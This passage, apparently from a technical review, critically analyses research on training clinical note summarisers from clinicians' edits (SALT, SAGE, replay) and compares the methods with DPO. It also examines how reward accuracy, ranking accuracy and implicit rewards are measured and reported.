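| Both (SALT) | 58.39 ± 0.57 | 62.13 ± 1.03 |

These are averages over five random samples of the training data, with 95% confidence intervals. Yao and colleagues describe the advantage of SALT as significant, but on ROUGE-1 its interval (57.82 to 58.96) overlaps with the interval for likelihood (57.49 to 58.05).

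Two averages can differ reliably even if their intervals overlap slightly, so an interval for the difference is a better test. The difference is 0.62 points. If the runs are independent, its margin is √(0.28² + 0.57²), or about 0.64, which gives an interval from about −0.02 to 1.26. This result is borderline, and the difference in medical concepts, 1.11 ± 1.48, is even less certain. These intervals reflect the choice of training examples and would probably be wider if they also allowed for a different group of physicians.

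Even a reliable difference would not show that the penalty on removed words was responsible, because SALT also applies the likelihood loss to the kept words of the original, while likelihood training on the edited text does not. Yao and colleagues count this fuller use of the data among the reasons for SALT's success. Separating the two effects would require a model trained on the edited text and the kept words of the original without any penalty, and the paper doesn't include one.

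The model in the middle row of the table scored almost as well as the one trained on the edited text, though its training data included none of the words the editors added. One explanation is that editors kept most of the wording, so a model can score well by preserving the style of the drafts. The paper gives no score for T5-small before training on the edits because the edited summaries are revisions of its own drafts, which would make the comparison unfair.

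### Counting repeated mistakes

Yao and colleagues devised a measure called SAGE, short for "System output Against the Generated and Edited sentence", because overlap with the edited text doesn't show whether a model still makes the mistakes that the editor removed. They assumed that users will tolerate some mistakes, but not the same ones over and over.

SAGE discards punctuation and very common words from a new summary and sorts the remaining words into groups. Words found only in the original text count as repeated mistakes, words found only in the edited text count as adopted corrections, and words found in both count as kept words. If the new model wrote "patient takes aspirin", SAGE would count one repeated mistake ("takes"), no adopted corrections and two kept words ("patient" and "aspirin"). Another version of SAGE counts medical concepts in the same way.

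The next table gives the counts relative to the model trained only with likelihood on the edited text, whose counts are set to 1.

| Training | Repeated mistakes | Adopted corrections | Kept words |
|---|---|---|---|
| Likelihood, less weight on added words | 0.982 | 0.889 | 1.005 |
| Likelihood, more weight on added words | 0.992 | 1.043 | 1.022 |
| Unlikelihood only | 0.833 | 0.824 | 0.977 |
| Both (SALT) | 0.946 | 0.926 | 1.029 |

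SALT's summaries contained 5.4% fewer of the removed words than those from likelihood training alone, but also 7.4% fewer of the added ones. Yao and colleagues conclude that SALT reduces repeated mistakes while increasing the use of both kept and added material. The word figures support the claimed increase only for kept words. The results for medical concepts fit the conclusion better, because SALT's summaries contained 6.8% more of the added concepts, 2.6% more of the kept ones and 1.0% fewer of the removed ones.

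Training with unlikelihood alone reduced repeated mistakes the most. The model used 16.7% fewer of the words and 10.6% fewer of the concepts that clinicians had removed. These counts should have gone up if training had made the removed words more probable, as the printed formula would. Unsurprisingly, the model also used 17.6% fewer of the words clinicians had added, since it had no examples of them.

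Changing the weight on added words changed how many of them the model adopted, as expected, but ROUGE-1 stayed almost the same (57.70 with less weight and 57.84 with more). SAGE can thus detect changes that an overall similarity score misses. But the paper gives no confidence intervals for SAGE, so the smaller differences may be due to chance.

SAGE also ignores context, so "daily" counts as a repeated mistake even if the new summary uses it correctly in another phrase. Removing common words could be a more serious problem, since many standard lists of them include "no", "not" and "doesn't". The paper doesn't specify its list, but if it used one of these lists, the score would not reflect whether a summary had adopted the "doesn't" that reverses the meaning of the aspirin sentence.

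### Reference summaries as imitation edits

Real edits are scarce, but many collections of texts already include human-written summaries. Yao and colleagues asked whether SALT could also use these summaries for training. They had the model summarise a text, then aligned its summary with the existing human one as if a person had edited the first into the second. They call the human summaries "imitation edits".

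On average, 45.59% of the tokens in the human summary had no match in the model's summary, compared with 6.17% for real edits. SALT would penalise the unmatched words in the model's summary, even though many of them would have been good alternatives.

Yao and colleagues used two filters to limit the damage. They penalised unmatched tokens only in runs of two or more, reasoning that isolated ones are often punctuation or plural endings. They also dropped pairs in which more than 60% of the model's tokens had no match. This reduced the share of changed tokens to 19.07% and removed 21.38% of the data.

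The rule about isolated tokens relabels them as kept, so SALT reinforces them even when they are errors. If the model wrote "patient takes one aspirin daily" and the reference had "two" in place of "one", then "one" would be an isolated mismatch, and training would make the wrong dose more probable. A safer rule would leave isolated tokens out of the loss. Yao and colleagues describe the filter only for imitation edits, where differences in wording are common. The filter would do more harm with real edits, because a clinician who changes a single word usually has a reason.

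One experiment used medical conversations on which T5-small had already finished training. More likelihood training on the same summaries lowered ROUGE-1 on separate evaluation data from 36.07 to 35.77, a sign of overfitting. SALT instead raised it slightly, to 36.16, and unlikelihood training alone raised it to 37.39. The model had already learned what it could from the reference summaries but could still learn from its own mistakes.

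They also tried data that the model had not seen, using 3,000 examples each from the medical conversations and two public collections of news summaries, CNN/Daily Mail and XSum. SALT scored higher than likelihood alone on all three:

| Source of the imitation edits | Before | Likelihood | SALT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Medical conversations | 36.01 | 36.09 | 36.57 |
| CNN/Daily Mail | 36.44 | 36.97 | 37.59 |
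| XSum | 17.40 | 26.56 | 27.03 |

The gains over likelihood training are 0.48, 0.62 and 0.47 points of ROUGE-1, close to the 0.62 on the clinicians' edits. The paper gives no intervals, but the agreement across three collections makes it less likely that the gains are due to chance. The agreement doesn't show whether the gains come from penalising unmatched words or from the additional likelihood training on matched ones.

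### Forgetting and replay

Training on the clinicians' edits made T5-small worse at its previous task. On the older conversations, its ROUGE-1 fell from 36.07 to 34.27 after likelihood training and to 34.79 after SALT. This is catastrophic forgetting, in which a model loses abilities as it adapts to new data. The older conversations last 9 minutes on average and have human transcripts, while the newer ones average 20 minutes and rely on speech recognition.

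The effect was much stronger in the news experiments. A model trained to summarise CNN/Daily Mail articles scored 36.24 on them. After further training on XSum, whose summaries are single sentences, its CNN/Daily Mail score fell to 26.02 with likelihood and 28.64 with SALT.

The usual remedy is replay, which mixes old examples into the new training data. Yao and colleagues added one old example for every two new ones. In ordinary replay, the model trains on the old reference summaries with the likelihood loss. In their version, RSALT, the model also summarises the old conversations, and training treats the reference summaries as imitation edits of the model's summaries.

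Likelihood training with ordinary replay scored 59.57 on the edited notes, 1.80 points more than without replay. SALT with RSALT scored highest, at 60.43 ± 0.61, which is 2.66 points above likelihood training alone. Likelihood training with ordinary replay achieves about two-thirds of that improvement without penalising removed words.

The replay experiments provide two more tests of what the words clinicians removed contribute to training. In each row of the next table, the two models differ only in whether they were trained on the edits with likelihood alone or with SALT. The margins on the differences again assume independent runs.

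| Replay of old data | Likelihood on edits | SALT on edits | Difference | Difference on older conversations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 57.77 | 58.39 | +0.62 ± 0.64 | +0.52 ± 0.37 |
| Ordinary | 59.57 | 59.60 | +0.03 ± 0.70 | −0.12 ± 0.39 |
| RSALT | 59.88 | 60.43 | +0.55 ± 0.75 | +0.02 ± 0.54 |

All three differences on the edited notes are positive, but none is clearly distinguishable from zero. With ordinary replay, which a developer could easily add, applying SALT to the edits made almost no difference. SALT's clearest benefit on the edits was reduced forgetting, and this benefit disappeared with either kind of replay.

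The evidence for RSALT itself is stronger. When training on the edits used likelihood alone, replacing ordinary replay with RSALT raised the score on the older conversations from 35.55 to 36.24 (a difference of 0.69 ± 0.48), back to about the model's original level of 36.07. For T5-small, the model's own mistakes on old data were at least as useful as the words clinicians had removed.

Replay can also slow learning of the new task. In the XSum experiment, SALT with RSALT raised the score on CNN/Daily Mail to 37.71, higher than before the XSum training, but reduced the score on XSum from 27.03 to 26.10.

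### A larger model and human judges

Yao and colleagues repeated some of the experiments with T5-large, which has about 770 million parameters, and report that the patterns were consistent with those of T5-small. The scores on the edited notes show some clear differences:

| Training | T5-small ROUGE-1 | T5-large ROUGE-1 | T5-large medical concepts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Likelihood | 57.77 | 64.28 | 64.90 |
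| SALT | 58.39 | 63.47 | 64.95 |
| Likelihood with ordinary replay | 59.57 | 62.49 | 62.86 |
| SALT with RSALT | 60.43 | 64.71 | 64.53 |

For T5-large, SALT's ROUGE-1 was 0.81 points lower than with likelihood alone, and the scores for medical concepts were almost equal. Ordinary replay, which had helped T5-small on these notes, lowered both scores. SALT with RSALT still had the highest ROUGE-1, but it was only 0.43 points above likelihood alone. The paper gives no intervals for T5-large, so these differences may also be noise.

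The test was not entirely fair to SALT, because the clinicians had edited T5-small's drafts rather than T5-large's. T5-large might never have written some of the words they removed, and unlikelihood has little effect on words that are already improbable. The edited text remains a useful example whichever model wrote the draft. A fair test would require edits of T5-large's own summaries, which Abridge could not collect for deployment and privacy reasons. Similarly, when a company replaces its model, the words removed from the old model's drafts may be less useful as negative examples for the new one.

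Yao and colleagues acknowledge that they lacked the computing power to test larger language models. Apart from T5, they used only a small version of GPT-2, for a comparison with DPO. Mishra and colleagues later applied SALT to the 7-billion-parameter Llama 2, but used edits by GPT models instead of clinicians.

GPT-4 and two medical students with hospital experience also ranked summaries from the original T5-small model, likelihood training, SALT, and SALT with RSALT. GPT-4 ranked 500 sets from each collection, using the conversation excerpt and a reference summary. It ranked SALT without replay highest on the edited notes and SALT with RSALT highest on the older conversations. The students ranked 25 sets from the older conversations, and their ranking agreed with GPT-4's.

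The students ranked only 25 sets, so their ranking is weak evidence. It also comes from the collection where RSALT had the advantage of training on similar examples. For privacy reasons, no human judge compared summaries of the visits whose notes the clinicians had edited. The researchers also did not return the retrained models to Abridge's users to measure whether those users needed to make fewer corrections.

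## Reward accuracy and the comparison of SALT with DPO

Yao and colleagues also used the clinicians' edits to compare SALT with DPO, taking the edited summary as the chosen text and the original as the rejected one. For this experiment they switched from T5 to the smallest version of GPT-2, a 2019 model with 117 million parameters, because Hugging Face's DPO software did not yet support models of T5's type.

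### The GPT-2 experiment

The table gives reward accuracy (how often the edited text has the higher implicit reward) and two text scores for a test set of 1,458 pairs. METEOR, like ROUGE-1, measures overlap with the edited text, but also credits synonyms and different forms of the same word. All scores run from 0 to 1.

| Training on the edits | Reward accuracy | ROUGE-1 | METEOR |
|---|---|---|---|
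| Likelihood on the edited text | 0.368 | 0.381 | 0.292 |
| Likelihood and unlikelihood (SALT) | 0.591 | 0.394 | 0.320 |
| DPO, β = 0.1 | 0.484 | 0.379 | 0.301 |
| DPO, β = 0.5 | 0.532 | 0.372 | 0.291 |

Yao and colleagues write that DPO is better than likelihood training alone, but the scores are mixed. DPO has higher reward accuracy at both β = 0.1 and β = 0.5. At β = 0.1, it also has higher METEOR, but its ROUGE-1 is lower by 0.002. At β = 0.5, it scores lower on every measure of the text itself. The paper gives no confidence intervals for this table. In the T5-small experiments, the intervals for ROUGE-1 were about ±0.003 to ±0.007 on this scale, so the ROUGE-1 difference at β = 0.1 means little.

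SALT scores highest in every column. It leads likelihood training by 0.013 in ROUGE-1, about twice its lead with T5-small. As before, some of this lead may come from the extra likelihood training on kept words.

The comparison with DPO has a similar weakness. SALT includes the full likelihood loss on the edited text and DPO does not, so SALT's advantage may not come from marking the changed words. A closer comparison would add a likelihood loss to DPO, which Hugging Face's *DPO Trainer* now allows. It would also help to know how GPT-2 scored before any training on the edits, because without that score one can't tell whether DPO improved the summaries.

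The clinicians edited T5-small's drafts, so GPT-2 wrote neither version of the text. An early version of Hugging Face's *DPO Trainer* documentation advises developers to begin with supervised fine-tuning, so that the model already produces texts like those in the pairs. Yao and colleagues used the original model as the reference, which suggests that they ran DPO without first training GPT-2 on the edited summaries.

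They also report a trade-off in which changing β to raise reward accuracy lowers the text scores. They tested only two values of β, and SALT did best on both reward accuracy and the text scores, so the trade-off applies at most to DPO on these data. They found it interesting that SALT had higher reward accuracy than DPO, although SALT's loss does not explicitly widen the gap between the two texts. How much this matters depends on what reward accuracy measures.

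### How software computes reward accuracy

The paper by Yao and colleagues prints the implicit reward without its logarithms, as β × [p(y) − p_ref(y)] instead of β × [log p(y) − log p_ref(y)]. This can change which text has the higher reward. For example, if training raises the probability of the edited text from 0.001 to 0.002 and that of the original from 0.10 to 0.11, the edited text has the larger increase with logarithms (0.693 against 0.095), but the original has the larger increase without them (0.01 against 0.001).

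This is probably only a misprint. The paper refers readers to the documentation of TRL, Hugging Face's library for preference training. Both the early and current versions of that documentation define the rewards as differences in log-probability multiplied by β. The paper's formula for the DPO loss also includes the logarithms.

β cannot change the reward accuracy of a model that has already been trained. It multiplies both rewards by the same positive number, so it changes the size of the difference between them but never its sign. The two DPO models in the table have different accuracies because β affected their training. This is also why one can compute reward accuracy for the likelihood and SALT models, whose losses contain no β. *RMGAP*, a benchmark discussed below, leaves β out of the implicit reward altogether.

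### Ties and the level of chance

Before training, the implicit rewards are all 0, so every pair is a tie. TRL counts a pair as correct only if the chosen reward is strictly higher. Apart from rounding errors, an untrained model therefore has a reward accuracy of 0, not the 0.5 one might expect.

Training breaks most of these ties, but it can't break a tie between two identical texts. If a clinician accepted a summary without changes, the edited text and the original always have the same reward. Such pairs may be common in the clinicians' data, because the edits were light.

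Suppose that 30% of pairs are unedited and therefore tie. TRL's rule counts ties as wrong, so a model that guesses on the other pairs will have a reward accuracy of 0.35, and even a perfect model can't exceed 0.70. *Why is Your Language Model a Poor Implicit Reward Model?* (Razin, Lin and colleagues, 2025) instead counts a tie as half correct. A model that orders 60% of the edited pairs correctly will score 0.42 under TRL's rule and 0.57 under this one.

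Yao and colleagues don't report how many test pairs were unedited, but if ties count as wrong, SALT's reward accuracy of 0.591 means that the two texts differ in at least 59.1% of pairs. Guessing would then score between about 0.30 and 0.50, so the 0.368 for likelihood training and the 0.484 for DPO at β = 0.1 may each be better or worse than guessing. Only SALT and DPO at β = 0.5 score above this range. Excluding unedited pairs from the measure would remove the ambiguity.

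A low score for likelihood training would not be surprising, because imitating edited notes teaches the model to write in their style, which can make the originals more probable too. The loss does not require the edited version of a new pair to gain more than the original.

### When the reward is right and the ranking is wrong

Ranking accuracy is a simpler metric. It measures whether the trained model gives the chosen text a higher probability than the rejected text, and it does not use the reference model. The table below shows the log-probabilities of the chosen and rejected texts, in that order, before and after training.

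| Reference model | Trained model | Change | Reward | Ranking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −20, −15 | −18, −15.5 | +2, −0.5 | correct | wrong |
| −20, −15 | −22, −19 | −2, −4 | correct | wrong |
| −20, −15 | −17, −17.5 | +3, −2.5 | correct | correct |
| −15, −20 | −16, −20 | −1, 0 | wrong | correct |

In the first three rows, the reference model gives the rejected text about 148 times (e⁵) the probability of the chosen one. Training in the first row reduces this factor to about 12, but the model is still far more likely to write the rejected text. In the second row, the factor drops to 20, but the chosen text becomes about seven times less probable. Reward accuracy counts this pair as correct because the probability of the rejected text fell by an even larger factor. In the last row, the reference model already gives the chosen text the higher probability and training preserves that order, but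 reward accuracy counts the pair as incorrect.

TRL also records the average log-probabilities of the chosen and rejected texts. A developer who checks these averages as well as reward accuracy can notice that the chosen texts are becoming less probable.

Some papers mix the two measures. *AgenticGen* (2026), on the automatic production of video advertisements, reports that DPO raised average "preference accuracy" from 50.18% to 57.41%. The first figure, for the model before DPO, is based on the probabilities of the texts, while the second is based on implicit rewards. If the earlier model served as the reference, its implicit rewards would all be zero, so some other score was necessary. But part of the apparent gain may come from the change of measure. Reporting ranking accuracy for both models would have avoided this.

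### Why DPO rarely reverses a ranking

*Preference Learning Algorithms Do Not Learn Preference Rankings* (Chen, Malladi and colleagues, 2024) measured how often published models rank preference pairs correctly and compared the results with the ranking accuracy that perfect training would produce.

To calculate this ideal, they use the share of people, a, who would prefer the chosen text. Under the Bradley-Terry model, the odds a/(1 − a) equal e raised to the difference in rewards. Combining this with the formula for the best possible model gives

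p*(chosen)/p*(rejected) = p_ref(chosen)/p_ref(rejected) × [a/(1 − a)]^(1/β).

Even perfect training does not always produce the right ranking. In the earlier example, the reference model gives the rejected text 148 times the probability of the chosen text. At β = 0.1, training reverses this ranking only if more than 62% of people prefer the chosen text, and at β = 0.5, only if more than 92% do. An edit usually records one person's preference, so the true share is unknown.

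The next table shows the results on AlpacaFarm, a collection of answers to general instructions, for four models from 2023 and 2024 with about 7 billion parameters each. The ideal accuracy depends on β, so the table gives its median over the range of β values that Chen and colleagues tried.

| Model | Ranking accuracy | Ideal | Adjusted for length | Ideal, adjusted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zephyr 7B DPO | 42% | 99% | 54% | 98% |
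| Tulu 2 7B DPO | 42% | 99% | 53% | 97% |
| Gemma 7B IT | 40% | 93% | 54% | 73% |
| Llama 2 7B Chat | 40% | 99% | 53% | 97% |

The gaps between actual and ideal accuracy range from 19 to 59 percentage points. Without adjusting for length, all four models rank fewer than half of the pairs correctly, partly because the chosen text tends to be longer and each additional word lowers the probability of the whole text. The same can happen with edits. When a clinician changes "Fish oil." to "Fish oil 2 capsules twice a day.", the five added words lower the probability of the corrected version. Adjusting for length reduces this disadvantage, but the adjusted figures are harder to interpret because models don't generate text according to length-adjusted probabilities.

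The DPO loss helps to explain the gap. Write c for the reference model's log-probability of the rejected text minus that of the chosen text, which is 5 in the example. The trained model ranks the pair correctly once it gives the chosen text at least the same probability as the rejected one. By then the difference between their log-probabilities has changed by c, so the margin between the implicit rewards is at least βc and the loss is at most −log σ(βc). The loss starts at 0.693. At β = 0.1, it has to fall to the following values:

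| Initial gap c | Loss at which the ranking reverses | Remaining weight on the pair |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.474 | 0.378 |
| 20 | 0.127 | 0.119 |
| 50 | 0.007 | 0.007 |

The last column is σ(−βc), the weight that DPO gives the pair when the ranking is about to reverse. This weight is 0.5 at the start of training. With a gap of 50, DPO has almost stopped training on the pair before the model ranks it correctly. Long texts can easily produce such a gap, since it takes only 100 words with an average difference of 0.5. In an edited pair, the shared opening adds nothing to the gap, so the ranking should be easier to reverse for light edits near the end of a text than for unrelated answers. A larger β makes reversal harder. With a gap of 5 and β = 0.5, the loss has to fall to 0.079 before the ranking reverses, even though this β gave the higher reward accuracy of the two DPO models in the GPT-2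 experiment.

Chen and colleagues then trained GPT-2, Pythia 2.8B and Llama 2 7B with DPO on Anthropic's human preference data on helpfulness and harmlessness, and tracked 1,000 of the training pairs. For Pythia, the loss on new data was lowest when fewer than 10% of the initially wrong rankings had become correct. The training loss had fallen mainly because the margins grew on pairs the model already ranked correctly. Further training corrected more rankings, but by then the model was overfitting. The pairs whose rankings were hardest to correct were much longer than the easy ones.

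This experiment used one dataset and models that are now old, but the relation between loss and ranking is exact and holds for any model. Chen and colleagues also found that fine-tuning on the preferred texts alone hardly raised ranking accuracy. This makes sense because such training doesn't show the model which texts are worse.

### Neither accuracy measures the model's own writing

Chen and colleagues consider ranking accuracy more important in practice than reward accuracy, because people use the text a trained model generates, and the model's probabilities determine that text directly. Still, they don't recommend ranking accuracy as a measure of quality. When they had GPT-4 compare Pythia's answers with another model's, Pythia's win rate rose with ranking accuracy early in training but later fell while ranking accuracy kept rising. They suspect that widening the margins too far damages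 the general writing ability the model had acquired before preference training.

Zhang and Ranganath (2025), in *Preference learning made easy*, make a more general case for such win rates. They require an evaluation to respect people's preferences and to weight each text by how often the model would write it. They prove that only a win rate, or a variant that rescales the preference probabilities, meets both conditions. Reward accuracy and ranking accuracy fail the second because they give every test pair the same weight, even if the model would almost never write either text. The GPT-2 experiment has this problem, since both texts in each pair derive from another model's draft.

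The proof depends on these two conditions, and measuring a win rate takes a lot of work because someone has to judge new texts. For edits, the nearest equivalent would be to return the retrained model to its users and compare how much they edit its drafts. ROUGE-1 and METEOR are better evidence than reward accuracy for SALT's advantage over DPO because they evaluate what the model writes, although they compare each new summary with only one edited version.

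Reward accuracy can be high even when training has made a model's answers worse. In an example by Gopalan and colleagues, DPO lowers the average reward. Nearly all the comparisons are between two answers that DPO orders correctly, so its reward accuracy is almost perfect, but it places the best answer last.

### How well implicit rewards generalise

A developer could also use a DPO-trained model to score new texts by their implicit rewards. The usual alternative is an explicit reward model, which is a language model with a small added component that turns the model's internal representation of the whole text into a score. *On the Limited Generalization Capability of the Implicit Reward Model* (2024) and several other earlier papers found implicit rewards less reliable on new data. To look for the cause, Razin and colleagues trained both kinds of reward model from the same language models,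 with the same data and loss.

They used six models with between 1 and 8 billion parameters and trained them on UltraFeedback, a collection of preferences about general answers. These are the average accuracies on new pairs:

| Test pairs | Explicit reward | Implicit reward |
|---|---|---|
| New pairs from UltraFeedback | 0.752 | 0.646 |
| The same pairs, paraphrased or translated | 0.665 | 0.602 |
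| Mathematics and code | 0.621 | 0.720 |

The explicit reward models did better on pairs from the same source, even when GPT-4.1 had reworded or translated the answers, but the implicit rewards did better on mathematics and code.

In a smaller experiment to isolate the effect of wording, Razin and colleagues wrote four answers that agreed with a statement and four that disagreed, and trained the models to prefer agreement. Both kinds of reward were perfectly accurate on these answers. On paraphrases, the explicit reward models were still perfect, but the accuracy of the implicit rewards fell to about 2%. Failing to recognise the paraphrases would have given about 50%, so the implicit rewards were consistently ranking the wrong answer higher.

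The explanation is that words compete for probability. Suppose a clinician changes "chest pain" to "Denies chest pain." Training raises the probability of "Denies" at the start of the summary, and softmax lowers the probability of other words there, including "No". The implicit reward of "No chest pain." can therefore fall, although it means the same as the clinician's version. An explicit reward model scores the internal representation of the whole text, which tends to be similar for texts with similar meanings.

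This matters for edits because a clinician supplies only one of many acceptable corrections. A DPO-trained model may get the reward wrong when a test pair corrects a familiar mistake in different words, so reward accuracy on new edits partly measures how consistently editors word their corrections. The effect may be smaller for SALT, because its penalty on removed words does not depend on how the clinician replaced them, but Razin and colleagues did not test SALT.

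A model can also have high reward accuracy without being able to write the preferred text. In another experiment, a 1-billion-parameter model was trained to tell correct from incorrect solutions to a graph problem, which was to find a route that visits every point exactly once and returns to the start. Its implicit rewards were 99.3% accurate on new graphs, compared with 98.0% for the explicit reward model, but it produced no correct routes when asked to find them. The probability of a correct solution can rise during training and still be far too low for the model ever to write it.

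More recent results also favour explicit reward models. *RMGAP* (2026) tests how well reward models handle diverse preferences. The implicit reward of Tulu 3 8B DPO chose the better of two answers in 55.4% of cases, compared with 68.0% for Skywork-Reward-V2, an explicit reward model. Both models are based on Llama 3.1 8B, but they had different training data, so the gap can't be attributed to the type of reward alone.

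### Explicit reward models trained on edits

Yao and colleagues doubted that anyone could train a good explicit reward model on edits, because an original summary and its edited version are harder to tell apart than, say, a positive and a negative film review. Chakrabarty, Laban and Wu trained a good one with 1,000 edited paragraphs in *AI-Slop to AI-Polish?* (2025).

The paragraphs came from LAMP, a collection of 1,282 AI-written passages of fiction and non-fiction that expert writers had edited to improve the style. Each passage has 150 to 400 words and about eight edits, so its two versions differ much more visibly than those of the clinicians' short summaries. LAMP also includes a quality score from 1 to 10 for each version. The most successful reward model learned both to predict these scores and to pick the better of two paragraphs. It used ModernBERT-Large, a fairly small model that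 processes text but doesn't generate it.

Chakrabarty and colleagues tested the reward models on five collections of paired texts. The table shows the models' average accuracy over all five and their accuracy on the LAMP pairs kept for testing.

| Model | LAMP test pairs | Average of five collections |
|---|---|---|
| ModernBERT, trained on pairs and scores | 72.6% | 74.3% |
| ModernBERT, trained on scores only | 76.1% | 73.4% |
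| Pangram, a detector of AI-written text | 56.5% | 65.0% |
| OpenAI o3, without special training | 41.4% | 64.3% |
| Skywork-Reward 8B, a general reward model | 54.2% | 60.5% |
| GPT-4o, without special training | 37.8% | 40.9% |

The general-purpose language models did worse than chance on the LAMP pairs, though they came out in 2024 and 2025, and newer ones may judge style better. Training on edits taught the reward models something that these general models had not learned. Most of what they learned can't be how to detect AI-written text, since Pangram, an AI-text detector, was only slightly better than chance on LAMP.

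However, one of the five collections inflates the overall average of 74.3%. It compares human with AI-written text, and both the best reward model and Pangram scored almost 100% on it. Without that collection, the reward model's average falls to 67.9% and its lead over o3 shrinks from 10 points to 4.4. The reward model also did no better than chance (51.0%) on the collection of crowdsourced preferences, which may depend on much besides style.

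The reward model also responded to single edits. When Chakrabarty and colleagues applied the experts' edits to a passage one at a time, the median score rose by about 0.2 points with each edit, although the model was trained only on unedited and fully edited passages. Such scores could give DPO a measure it lacks of how much each edit improves the text. But a model trained on the style of fiction would be unlikely to detect a wrong dose, so medical notes would need their own reward model.

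They also tested whether the scores could improve new text. They fine-tuned GPT-4o and Llama 3.1 70B to imitate the experts' editing, had them produce 20 edited versions of each of 100 drafts, and discarded versions that scored lower than the draft. Nine professional writers then ranked the draft, a randomly chosen version and the highest-scoring version. The highest-scoring version ranked 1.58 on average, against 2.09 for the random version and 2.26 for the draft, so most of the improvement came from choosing among the edited versions. The writers' preferences matched the reward model's in 66% of comparisons, and in 72.2% of those where the scores differed by more than one point.

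## Edits written by GPT models

Hospitals and software companies rarely release clinicians' edits, because the notes contain private patient data. In *Synthetic Imitation Edit Feedback for Factual Alignment in Clinical Summarization*, Mishra, Yao and colleagues (2023) had ChatGPT write edits instead. They trained GPT-2 and Llama 2 on the resulting pairs, and DPO did better than ordinary likelihood training. A year later, in *SYNFAC-EDIT*, Mishra and colleagues used GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 as editors and added SALT to the comparison. Their GPT-2 had 1.5 billion parameters and their Llama 2 had 7 billion, compared with 117 million for the GPT-2 in the first comparison of SALT with DPO.

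### Two ways of making pairs

Both studies used MIMIC-III, a public database of anonymised hospital records. The model reads an account of a hospital stay and writes the instructions the patient takes home. The researchers trained the model on 5,000 examples and tested it on 128.

One way to make a preference pair is to have GPT worsen instructions that a clinician wrote. GPT reads the account and the instructions, lists edits that would do this, and applies them. Each edit either adds something the patient doesn't need or omits something important. The prompt specifies equal numbers of additions and omissions and allows at most five extra words. The clinician's text is the chosen one and GPT's version the rejected one.

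The other way is to have GPT improve a weak draft. A small model, apparently GPT-2, first learns the task from 20,000 other examples and drafts the instructions. GPT then adds important information and removes what is unnecessary, under the same limits. The improved version is the chosen text and the draft is the rejected one, as with a real correction.

One patient had bled heavily while taking blood thinners. The clinician's instructions were to seek help for chest pain, shortness of breath, palpitations, lightheadedness or abdominal pain. GPT-4 made them worse by removing "shortness of breath" and "palpitations" and adding three conditions from the account. A doctor judged both omissions harmful and all three additions harmless. GPT-3.5 also removed two symptoms, but its other seven edits only inserted words such as "and" and "Please". It also dropped a note about time off work without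 listing the removal as an edit.

In the 2023 study by Mishra and colleagues, most of the harm came from omissions, although they call the harmful edits hallucinations. Their annotators, a doctor and two medical students, judged 72% of GPT-4's omissions and 35% of its additions harmful. For GPT-3.5 the figures were 71% and 19%. In one example, the "additions" were all sentences that the instructions already contained, so the spoiled version differed almost only in what it left out.

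SALT has little to penalise when the rejected text leaves something out, because an omission adds no words. In the GPT-3.5 example, the penalty would fall largely on "Please". The model learns about the missing symptoms from the likelihood loss on the chosen text, which ordinary training also uses. If SALT rewards kept words in both versions, as in Yao and colleagues' formula, it makes "lightheadedness" more probable straight after "chest pain", where GPT-4 had cut two symptoms. DPO would make it less probable there, so it would probably handle this kind of error better.

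### Results with inserted errors

The table shows the results for pairs with inserted errors. ROUGE-L resembles ROUGE-1 but counts only words that appear in the same order in both texts. The factual score is GPT-4's rating from 1 to 10. For the last column, two medical students compared summaries with those of the likelihood-trained model and chose the more accurate one each time.

| Model | Editor | Training | ROUGE-L | Medical concepts | Factual score | Wins over likelihood |
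|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | – | Likelihood | 34.51 | 31.83 | 3.96 | – |
| GPT-2 | GPT-3.5 | DPO | 34.70 | 32.82 | 4.24 | 62% |
| GPT-2 | GPT-3.5 | SALT | 34.34 | 32.03 | 4.04 | 44% |
| GPT-2 | GPT-4 | DPO | 37.35 | 34.76 | 4.42 | 78% |
| GPT-2 | GPT-4 | SALT | 38.55 | 36.47 | 4.60 | 72% |
| Llama 2 | – | Likelihood | 38.03 | 35.47 | 6.48 | – |
| Llama 2 | GPT-3.5 | DPO | 38.15 | 36.30 | 6.61 | 60% |
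| Llama 2 | GPT-3.5 | SALT | 38.32 | 36.85 | 6.54 | 56% |
| Llama 2 | GPT-4 | DPO | 40.47 | 36.82 | 6.71 | 60% |
| Llama 2 | GPT-4 | SALT | 40.50 | 37.51 | 6.82 | 74% |

With GPT-4's edits, SALT scores higher than DPO on all three automatic measures for both models, although its lead in ROUGE-L for Llama 2 is only 0.03 points. With GPT-3.5's edits, DPO scores higher on every measure for GPT-2, and the students preferred the output of ordinary likelihood training to that of SALT. The results for Llama 2 with these edits are mixed.

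Mishra and colleagues write that SALT with GPT-4's edits "excelled in all metrics", but DPO did better in the human judgements for GPT-2, winning 78% of its comparisons with likelihood training to SALT's 72%. The students reviewed only 50 summaries, so the difference is three summaries and could easily be chance. Their 14-point preference for SALT with Llama 2 is uncertain for the same reason. The students never compared SALT with DPO directly.

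The automatic scores are averages over five random samples of the training data, but the paper gives no intervals for them. GPT-4 both edited the summaries and judged factual accuracy, so its ratings may favour models trained on its own criteria for errors. The penalty in the printed SALT formula has the wrong sign, so it is somewhat unclear how the program treated the rejected words.

### Repairs that people did not prefer

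The annotators also compared the two versions in ten sample pairs. They preferred the spoiled version in only 7% of judgements, so the labels on those pairs were mostly right. But they preferred the repaired version in only 27% of judgements for GPT-4 and 33% for GPT-3.5 (8 and 10 out of 30, if all three annotators judged all ten pairs), so they would usually have swapped the chosen and rejected texts. The sample is tiny and the annotators often disagreed about the repairs, but it provides no evidence that the repairs were reliable improvements.

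The annotators found about half of the additions useful (52% for GPT-4 and 47% for GPT-3.5) but only 12% and 8% of the omissions. The prompt may partly explain this, because it required an omission for every addition. For a patient recovering from heart surgery, GPT-4 added a sentence naming the operation and removed the advice to keep creams and lotions off the wound. GPT-3.5 made the same two edits and also removed the advice not to drive for about a month. The doctor valued the added sentence but none of the deletions.

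GPT-2 improved on these pairs all the same. With GPT-4's repairs, SALT raised its ROUGE-L from 34.51 to 36.95 and won 74% of comparisons with likelihood training. DPO left ROUGE-L almost unchanged at 34.30 but won 72%. Llama 2, in contrast, got worse:

| Training of Llama 2 | Editor | ROUGE-L | Medical concepts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Likelihood | – | 38.03 | 35.47 |
| DPO | GPT-3.5 | 36.48 | 34.51 |
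| SALT | GPT-3.5 | 34.87 | 32.84 |
| DPO | GPT-4 | 34.92 | 32.95 |
| SALT | GPT-4 | 34.70 | 32.04 |

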